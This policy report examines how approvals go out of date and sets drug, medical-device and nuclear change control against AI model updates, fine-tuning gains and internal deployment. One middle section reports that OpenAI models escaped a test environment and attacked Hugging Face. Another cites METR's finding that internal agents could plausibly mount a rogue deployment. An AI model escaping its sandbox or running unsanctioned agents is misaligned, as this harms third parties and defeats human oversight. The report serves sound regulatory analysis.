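# Regulating Dangerous Capabilities That Emerge After Approval: Lessons for AI from Drugs, Dual-Use Research, Mergers and Exports

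## How an approval can go out of date

Many activities need official permission before they can start. A drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell a new medicine. A laboratory that wants public money to work on a dangerous virus has to satisfy the funder's reviewers. Large companies often need a competition authority's clearance to merge, and makers of sensitive technology need a licence to export it. The legal terms for these permissions mostly differ, but this report calls them all "approvals". The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which sets ground rules for US federal agencies, similarly defines a "license" to include a permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter or "other form of permission".

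An approval is a judgement about a particular thing, based on the evidence available on a particular day. A car can pass the MOT, the annual British vehicle test, and become unsafe within days while still holding the same certificate. nidirect's *The MOT certificate* warns drivers in Northern Ireland that the certificate covers only the testable items at the time of the test and is no evidence of the car's condition at any other time.

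Drug licensing has traditionally been a yes-or-no decision too. *Adaptive licensing* (2012), a review of proposals for approving drugs in stages, describes how an experimental therapy is presumed to become a fully vetted one at the moment of licensing. Licensing changes the drug's legal status but not the drug itself, and that status then tends to stay fixed while other things change. IRGC (2018), a Swiss-based body that studies risk governance, warned after a conference on the subject that a one-time decision may leave gaps in risk management where conditions change quickly. This problem is called post-approval drift, a growing gap between what the regulator approved and what now exists, what people now do with it, or what anyone now knows about it.

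### Four kinds of drift

Sometimes the holder of an approval changes the approved product, as when a driver's car passes its annual test and the driver fits a much bigger engine the week after. This is the easiest kind of drift to legislate for, because the holder knows about the change and the law can require them to report it. But there are many changes, most of them trivial, and together they can add up to a different product even though no single one seems worth reporting.

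People can also start using an unchanged product differently, as when a builder uses a family hatchback that passed its test to haul bricks. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012) points out that once a drug is on the market, doctors may prescribe it for any condition, including ones for which the trials gave little or no evidence. The patients also differ from those in the trials, which often leave out people who are sicker or who take other medicines. The manufacturer may not know how far use has spread, or may know and welcome the sales.

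An approval can also go out of date because the surroundings change. A bicycle lock that an insurer approved last year has not changed, but thieves can now buy a cheap tool that opens it in seconds. A merger that looked harmless because a strong rival remained looks worse when the rival closes. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for regulating the most capable AI, compares an AI program to a carpenter, whose abilities depend partly on the available tools. A program that is given a search engine or a calculator can do more, even if nobody has altered the program itself. In such cases it is hard to say who should report the change, because the approval holder has done nothing and someone else may have the relevant information.

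Last, someone may discover a danger that was there from the start, as when a car maker learns that an airbag it has fitted for years can burst and spray metal. This happened with the antibiotic trovafloxacin. According to the Institute of Medicine, none of the 7,000 patients in its pre-approval trials had serious liver problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug in December 1997, and sales began two months later. Within seven months of approval, the agency had received more than 100 reports of liver toxicity, and some of those patients needed transplants or died.

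The trials could miss it because they had too few patients. If a harm strikes one patient in *n*, the chance of seeing no case among 7,000 patients is (1 − 1/*n*)^7000, which drops below 5% only when *n* is smaller than about 2,300. So a trial of that size with no cases is compatible with liver failure in one patient in 2,500, or 400 in every million. Rarer harms are even harder to detect. A newer rotavirus vaccine caused an extra case of bowel obstruction in roughly one of every 51,000 to 68,000 vaccinated infants, and only monitoring after licensing revealed it. The Institute of Medicine's *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007) rejects the idea that every withdrawn drug is proof of a reviewer's mistake, because approval is not "a lifetime guarantee of safety and efficacy".

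Real cases combine these. Trovafloxacin's most serious injuries occurred in patients who had taken it for more than two weeks, so the harm depended on how doctors used the drug as well as on the drug itself. Separating the kinds is still useful because a duty to report changes does nothing about a danger that nobody has noticed yet, and better monitoring of side effects reveals little about a competitor going out of business.

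### What a regulator needs after saying yes

A regime needs six things to cope with drift: a baseline, conditions, triggers, a means of detection, a reopening power and a remedy. Because these depend on one another, a regime that lacks any one of them can fail.

The baseline is the recorded description of what the regulator approved. Without one, nobody can show that the product has changed, and the holder can keep claiming that it hasn't. A baseline with too little detail is nearly as bad. For example, an inspector can use a chassis number to confirm that a car is the one that passed, but not to detect that its engine has been replaced.

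Conditions are duties attached to an approval. The Institute of Medicine's 2007 committee wanted Congress to make sure that the FDA could impose a range of conditions on drugs, such as sale only through specially trained doctors or certain pharmacies, further trials, active surveillance for side effects, and a moratorium on advertising to consumers. If an approval has no conditions, a holder who pushes the product into riskier uses has not breached it, and the regulator must either challenge the whole approval or tolerate those uses.

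A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to report, stop or seek fresh approval. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems, would allow suspension or revocation after a material incident, after the discovery that the evidence was wrong or incomplete, after a change beyond the approved scope, or when regulators update their policy thresholds. These triggers deal well with changes made by the holder, but they catch a change in the surroundings only if an incident follows or a regulator thinks to move the threshold. A date can also be a trigger. The 2007 committee recommended that the FDA evaluate all new data on each newly approved type of molecule within five years, whether or not anyone had raised an alarm. Without triggers, visible evidence of a problem can accumulate while no one has a duty to act on it, and the decision to speak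 up is left to whoever has the most to lose by doing so.

A trigger is useless if no one learns that the event has happened. Regulators can find out through inspections, user reports, repeat testing or record-keeping. Without these, they can't tell whether a lack of reported problems means that there are none. The 2007 committee called the FDA's system for collecting reports of side effects "outdated and inefficient", a serious criticism because the agency learns about rare harms largely after approval.

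The reopening power is the legal authority to review something again after approving it. The *Administrative Procedure Act* defines "licensing" to include suspending, revoking, modifying and conditioning a licence, but this definition doesn't give an agency the power to do these things. That power has to come from the law behind each particular licence. A regulator without it can only ask for changes when it learns of a danger. The FDA was partly in this position in 2007. An Institute of Medicine committee found that the agency lacked clear authority to enforce its requirements on drug companies and relied on negotiation and public pressure, which left safety decisions dependent on personal influence and changing politics. Congress passed new powers that same year, but five years later the Institute's second committee found that the FDA had not yet taken full advantage of them.

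A remedy is an action the regulator can take when a review finds a problem. With trovafloxacin, the FDA could add new liver warnings to the label and restrict the drug to hospital inpatients with infections that threatened life or limb, without banning it. If no remedy exists, the product stays in use on the same terms whatever the review finds. If the only remedy is total withdrawal, a careful regulator will hesitate, because withdrawing a useful drug also harms patients.

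### The AI terms, and where the parts are missing

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as making predictions or writing text, and most current models learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives this and most of the definitions that follow. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts and largely determine what the model does with an input, so anyone with a copy of the weights has, for most purposes, the model. A system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as a chat window and content filters. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

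Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, to suit it to a task or improve it generally. Safeguards are measures to prevent harm. The model may have learned to refuse certain requests, or a separate program called a classifier may block them. Jailbreaking means using prompts that get past those safeguards. A new jailbreak is an example of a danger that was there from the start, because the model already had the ability and its safeguards were weaker than its builders thought.

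Outsiders may be unable to tell whether an AI model has changed since it was tested. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell online access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none published information that would let an outsider confirm that the model customers now use is the one that was tested. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times. A company can also change a system's behaviour without changing the weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting a classifier. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that might deter outsiders from testing for changes. Abraham and Bucknall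 looked only at public information, and a single rater did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. The companies may well keep good internal records, and an inspector with the right to demand them would be better placed than the public to check for changes.

An open-weight release puts a model's weights online for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such releases, points out that nobody can recall these models afterwards, and that users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or jailbreaking. The developer can take down the download page, but the copies people have already downloaded remain, so even full legal authority over the developer would not provide a remedy.

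In internal deployment, only the organisation that built a model uses it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have used recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in-house before releasing them, and that developers can use their best models to help build the next ones. A rule triggered by public release does not cover any of this use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a primer on internal deployment, said that governance of the practice appeared to be absent.

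### Three things "cleared" can mean

Few AI models hold an approval in the legal sense. When people say that a developer or government has "cleared" a model, they may mean any of three different things.

For AI models, the approval is most often the developer's own decision to release. Many leading developers follow a written safety framework, which usually commits the company to apply specified protections if a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability. The framework can contain a baseline, triggers and even a promise to withdraw a model. But where it is purely voluntary, the company that wrote it also judges whether it has complied, and can rewrite it.

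The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

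The order does not require developers to take part or to wait for a favourable result. Section 3(c) adds that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits what officials may require under the order, but Congress could still create a licence by statute. *New AI Executive Order*, by lawyers at Jenner & Block, notes that companies can choose when and how to engage, though one that declines testing could face criticism if its model later proves harmful. A developer that passes such a test gains useful information and perhaps some goodwill, but no permission that the government could later suspend.

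Formal permission means the developer may not go ahead until an authority agrees. It exists for some narrower AI products, above all medical devices. The FDA can authorise a device together with a plan for later changes, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on documenting fine-tuned models. The plan lists the modifications the maker intends, such as retraining, and specifies how it will carry them out and what results each must achieve. Changes that stay within the plan need no new application. If a modification misses its targets, FDA guidance recommends that the maker record the failure and leave the device unchanged.

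## How AI models and labs become more dangerous after clearance

A plan for later changes suits a medical device because one manufacturer makes the changes and knows about them in advance. Far more people can change what a general-purpose AI model does. The developer updates it, customers fine-tune it, and programmers elsewhere write software that lets it act on its own. A model can also turn out to be more dangerous than its testers realised, even if nobody has changed it.

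These events can raise a model's ability, meaning what it can do when a skilled user tries to get the most out of it. They can also raise access, meaning how many people can use that ability. Ability rises if another month of training enables a model to break into company networks that it couldn't break into before. If the model already had that skill but refused to use it, and someone finds a way past the refusals, only access rises. Access also rises when a developer opens a restricted model to the public. The developer can reduce access again by repairing a filter or shortening the customer list, but the ability stays in the weights.

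### Updates by the developer

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview twice in the spring of 2026 and got noticeably different results. Anthropic announced the model on April 7. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes AISI's first round of tests. In one exercise, "The Last Ones", the testers gave the model access to a simulated company network and told it to attack. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment.

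Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development, under the same product name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", luck alone would still put the newer one at least three successes ahead about one time in eight. But the first completion of "Cooling Tower" also suggests real improvement between versions, as does a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group that combined cyber test results into a single index. Epoch AI found the April version of Mythos Preview much stronger than an early internal one, and about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. AISI concluded that later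 versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what the best AI can do.

The developer always knows when it has updated a model, but it has to repeat the tests to learn what the update did. Detecting and measuring a change is harder for outsiders. AISI could measure the difference because Anthropic supplied the newer version. A tester without that cooperation would have kept citing the earlier result of 3 out of 10.

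### Fine-tuning, tools and more computation per answer

Other people can make a model more capable without the developer's help. The standard survey of how they do it, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), is now three years old. It sorts "post-training enhancements", which improve a model after its initial training, into five groups: teaching the model to use tools, writing better prompts, wrapping the model in software that organises its work, generating many answers and choosing among them, and preparing better data for fine-tuning.

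Gains on different tests are hard to compare. Ten extra points on a maths exam may represent more or less progress than ten extra points on a history quiz. So Davidson and colleagues converted each gain into the extra training computation, or compute, that would have produced it. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a model without the enhancement would need an estimated *C′* to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is *C′*/*C*. For example, if a model with a calculator scores as well as a model without one that had five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

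Toolformer shows how the estimates work. It is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, and it beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, maths and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those questions was equivalent to using more than 20 times as much. The exact gain is unknown because nobody had trained a model without tools that matched Toolformer's score. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

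Davidson and colleagues analysed fourteen techniques in this way, including these five:

| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Use of a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
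| LATS agent | Software that lets a model divide up a task and learn from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Verification | A checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data cleaning | Fine-tuning on carefully prepared scientific text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on maths | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains that could be estimated were above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%, although data cleaning was a clear exception. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million or around that, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more organisations could therefore afford the improvements than could afford the original training run.

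These figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues based them on other people's papers rather than their own experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on maths questions also doesn't make a model as useful overall as one with 20 times the training compute, since a calculator helps with maths but not with translation. Narrow gains still matter to a regulator, because a large gain in one dangerous field may be all that a malicious user needs. One example Davidson and colleagues gave was a model connected to robotic equipment for making chemicals.

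Since 2023 developers have built some of these techniques into the models. They train reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, to work through a problem at length before answering. Previously, users had to ask for this in a prompt. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around that time, mostly in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

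AISI's newer tests show that models hack better when they can use more computation per task. AISI measures this computation in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For one set of hacking tasks, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare results over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that limit, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed. In the network exercises, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that budget. Recent models benefit the most from larger budgets, so the same model weights can be considerably better at hacking when the user can pay for more computation.

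Who could notice such changes depends mainly on where the model runs. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, the developer can inspect the training data and test the result. It can also see when an account starts using far more tokens. It sees less of the tools connected to the model, because the software that links a model to a laboratory or a company network usually runs on the customer's side, and the developer receives only the text exchanged with the model. Users of an open-weight model can do all of this on their own computers, with no record that the developer or a regulator could request.

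### Abilities that the tests missed

A pre-release test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown it can do so, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack the ability. The cause may instead be a small budget, clumsy software around the model, a badly worded instruction or bad luck. Later users can therefore get a model to succeed at tasks it failed in testing, without changing the model.

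Mythos Preview failed AISI's first "Cooling Tower" test because it got stuck in the part that used ordinary office computers. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the test had hardly measured that skill.

Testers can easily miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model completes some dangerous task once in every 20 tries, on average, and the tries are independent. If testers try ten times, there is about a 60% chance that the model fails every time, and they could reasonably report that it never succeeded. A user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Testers also have to divide their budget among all the tasks on their list, while an attacker can spend a whole budget on one.

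A test can also be too easy to measure what a model can do. The longest task in AISI's hacking suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit on tokens. Once a model gets nearly everything right, testers can't tell how much more it can do. Models now reach this point quickly. AISI measures the length of task, in human working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, though two models are too few to establish a new one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities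 useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A test result is a lower bound on a model's skill only under conditions like those of the test. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the model's successes do not prove that it could break into a well-defended company. A pre-release test can overstate the damage a model would do while understating its skill.

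To allow for later improvements, Davidson and colleagues suggested a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures below the level of ability that testers consider dangerous. This makes sense when such improvements are cheap and likely, but it also restricts some models that would never have become dangerous. The researchers could not say how large the buffer should be, because nobody knew how much several enhancements would improve a model when combined.

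### Failure of safeguards

When a safeguard fails, the model's abilities stay the same, but more people can use the dangerous ones. If evaluators test a model only with its refusals and filters switched on, a low score could mean either that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that the safeguards are hiding it. After a jailbreak, a model with the hidden skill is far more dangerous than one without it. Evaluators who also test without the safeguards know in advance what a failure would expose.

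The person who finds a weakness often knows of it before anyone else, and may have strong reasons to keep quiet. A developer that monitors conversations can catch misuse on its own service if the monitoring recognises it. Outside researchers can search for weaknesses if the terms of service allow it, but their reports are useful only if someone at the company reads them.

Limiting the number of users is a safeguard too. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic first released the stronger version of Mythos Preview only to participants in Project Glasswing. AISI expects that access to capabilities restricted in this way may spread over time. The developer could accept more customers, or a competitor could build an equally capable model and sell it to everyone. In the second case, the competitor's decision would make the first developer's approval out of date.

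### Dangerous abilities in models that nobody has released

These routes all start with a model that has reached customers, but developers use their newest models in-house first. A company can therefore have a model with a dangerous ability months before it asks anyone for permission to sell it. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

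In July 2026 two OpenAI models caused harm outside the company while it was testing how well they could exploit vulnerable software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for material that would help them complete the test. *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (ABC News, 2026) identifies one as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more advanced, then-unreleased model. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its models' role on July 21. The immediate consequences were limited.

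Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of an AI system escaping its developer's control in the way researchers had long feared. The timing is just as important for a regulator, because the attack happened during a test, so a rule requiring safety tests before release would not have prevented it. The victim had to work out much of what was going on by itself, and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, includes the coverage of safeguards during internal testing in its analysis of what went wrong.

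A company can also become more dangerous as a whole, by getting faster at making stronger models. METR tried to measure this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It placed a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, in the company for eleven weeks from August 12. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

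METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

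The public evidence is weaker than the headline implies. Other reasonable analyses of the index give estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR said this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less specialised for tests than its competitors' models. The result also provides little evidence about messy work without clear right answers.

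METR had more evidence than this, but readers cannot assess it because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. That worry is sensible, but it means the public has to take METR's word for the strongest part of the case. Public models alone would have shown less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at them could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models rule out that reading.

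Doubling overall progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), who is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, better methods must arrive roughly two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. With compute on its old path, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to around ten times the labour.

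Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close. This is weaker support than it looks, because METR (2026) had warned in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report that people answer surveys of this kind inaccurately. In the same review, METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. But METR thought that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, and that the company's argument had overlooked a large acceleration short of full automation.

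Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for such an acceleration. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July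 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in the filing for its planned IPO that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it amended the filing to say that it had met it. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on what it had observed from current ones. A reviewer who examined only the models on sale could not have reached the same conclusion.

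## Deciding which changes need fresh approval

Companies often change a product after it is approved, for example by finding a cheaper supplier, moving production to another factory or rewriting some software. Most of these changes make no difference to safety. A regulator that reviewed every one would have little time for anything else, but if it reviewed none, its approval would soon cover products it had never assessed. Change control sorts changes into those that need approval first, those that need only notice, and those that the company can just record. An AI regulator would face the same problem, since the two versions of Mythos Preview that AISI tested shared a name but differed noticeably in hacking skill.

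### Three tiers for drugs

US drug regulation sorts changes by how much harm they could do. *§ 314.70 Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to notify the FDA of every change to the conditions established in its new drug application (NDA), apart from variations the application already allows. The company's other obligations depend on the change's potential to damage the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness.

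| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (major change) | Get the FDA's approval before selling the changed drug | A different method of sterilising the drug |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before selling it | Finishing a protein drug in larger batches, on different equipment |
| Minimal (minor change) | Describe the change in the next annual report | Removing an ingredient that affects only the colour |

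The company classifies each change, but the FDA has 30 days to object to those classified as moderate. If the FDA replies that the change is major or that information is missing, the company must hold back the changed drug. Otherwise, sales can begin while the review continues. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop distributing the changed drug.

The rule is also more lenient toward changes that add protection. A company with new evidence of a side effect can strengthen most warnings on the label as soon as the FDA receives its notice, but it generally needs approval before weakening them. This makes sense because delaying a new warning can injure patients, while delaying the removal of an old one mostly costs the company sales.

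All of this applies only when the company changes something, so a danger that emerges in an unchanged drug has to be discovered in other ways.

### Devices and the trouble with small steps

The FDA applies a broader test to medical devices. A manufacturer must generally make a new submission if a modification affects the device's intended use or "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The manufacturer again makes the first judgement about whether a change meets the test.

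This test can miss a build-up of small changes. In separate guidance on device changes, the FDA partly addresses this by telling manufacturers to compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, not with the most recent version. But each new clearance resets the comparison. Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows, often without a clinical trial, that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. That device may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one.

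The ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball moving inside a metal cup, came at the end of a long chain of such comparisons. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain back through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy, the Johnson & Johnson company that made the hip, did not have to run a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them worldwide. In British registry data, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed it replaced within five years.

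Even if each comparison in such a chain is reasonable, the last device can have a combination of features that nobody has tested in patients. If reviewers accept one device too readily, that mistake can also carry over to all its successors.

### Approving changes in advance

Artificial hips change every few years, but a company could retrain diagnostic software every month. Sending each version to the FDA would be slow. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI after approval, notes that makers generally lock their devices instead, leaving the software unchanged once it is authorised. A locked model can perform worse as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients. This gradual decline isn't a reportable event, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it.

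The alternative is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a plan for later changes that the FDA can authorise along with the device. Congress has written this option into medical device law. The FDA issued guidance on using PCCPs for AI in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. In the 2024 version, a plan has three parts.

The description of modifications lists the changes the maker intends, with a reason for each and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining a model on images from two more brands of scanner could qualify, but a plan to "improve the model" would not.

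The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test those changes, from handling data and retraining the model to evaluating its performance and releasing the update. The maker has to set the pass marks beforehand so that it can't lower them after seeing the results. The test data should be independent of the data used to build the model and should generally come from different hospitals or clinics.

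The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. For example, if a change might improve results for most patients but worsen them for children, the protocol needs a test that would reveal this.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. If it finds problems that the maker can't resolve, it may authorise the device without the plan. If it authorises the plan too, the maker can release an update and keep a record of it, without a new submission, as long as the plan covers the change and the maker has followed the protocol and met its targets.

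If the plan doesn't include the change, the ordinary test for modified devices applies. If the plan includes it but the maker departed from the protocol or missed a target, the maker will probably need to file a new submission before releasing the update. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. A departure from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order.

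Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, has already gone through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it rules out). The developers made sure that no patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets, and checked that the update did not perform worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

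The fixed targets matter because comparisons with the previous version can allow a slow decline. If each update may lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates can lose ten points in total while each passes its comparison. A fixed target limits the total loss because every version must reach the score that the FDA accepted at the start.

The law on these plans also guards against the chain of comparisons that led to the ASR XL. If a company updates its device under a plan, anyone who then uses that device as the older product in a 510(k) comparison must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, without the planned changes. This protection lasts only until the FDA clears a later submission that includes the updates. The updated device can then serve as the older product in comparisons, although the FDA does not intend to review again whether the earlier updates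 were adequate.

### Few companies have used the plans

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, according to *AEGIS*, but few came with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a count by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues, who found that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The FDA authorised the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

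*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure of 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%, though even on this count five in six devices had no plan. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they leave only 15 of the 43 plans for late 2023 and all of 2025. The researchers probably identified devices or plans differently.

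Dabek and colleagues called this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and concluded that unidentified barriers were hindering companies. One plausible barrier is that a company must predict which changes it will want and describe them precisely enough to test. A company that expects to replace its whole model in two years may see little point in doing so.

About 90% of the plans had a list of modifications, 83% had a protocol and 72% had an impact assessment. Since the FDA expects all three, the agency may have reviewed some parts that are missing from the available documents. Even so, doctors and rival researchers can't check a protocol without access to it. Neither study measured patient outcomes, so they provide no evidence about whether devices updated under these plans have been safer.

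Other regulators are taking up the idea. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a similar exception in European law for changes that the provider of a high-risk system defines at the start.

The plans are harder to apply to generative AI. Fibresolve answers a narrow question, so its developers can measure how often it is right. A chatbot that discusses any symptom has no equivalent measure, and retraining it to explain test results better could alter its advice about chest pain. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before and after sale. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which examines the use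 of language models to grade medical AI, reports that the FDA suggests in its paper running benchmarks again on modified devices. The FDA also asks how to evaluate AI that supervises other AI, but does not specify what evidence a company needs when it has used an AI grader to choose an update.

### Testing a change against the safety case

A nuclear plant operator can't list every future change either. Under the US rule, the eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, the need for approval therefore depends on how a change would affect the plant's safety case. The baseline is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that could happen there and the evidence that its equipment would handle them.

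The operator may make a change without prior approval if it doesn't alter the technical specifications in the licence and meets none of eight criteria. Four of the criteria concern known dangers, and they require approval for any change that would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already analysed, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of such an accident or malfunction.

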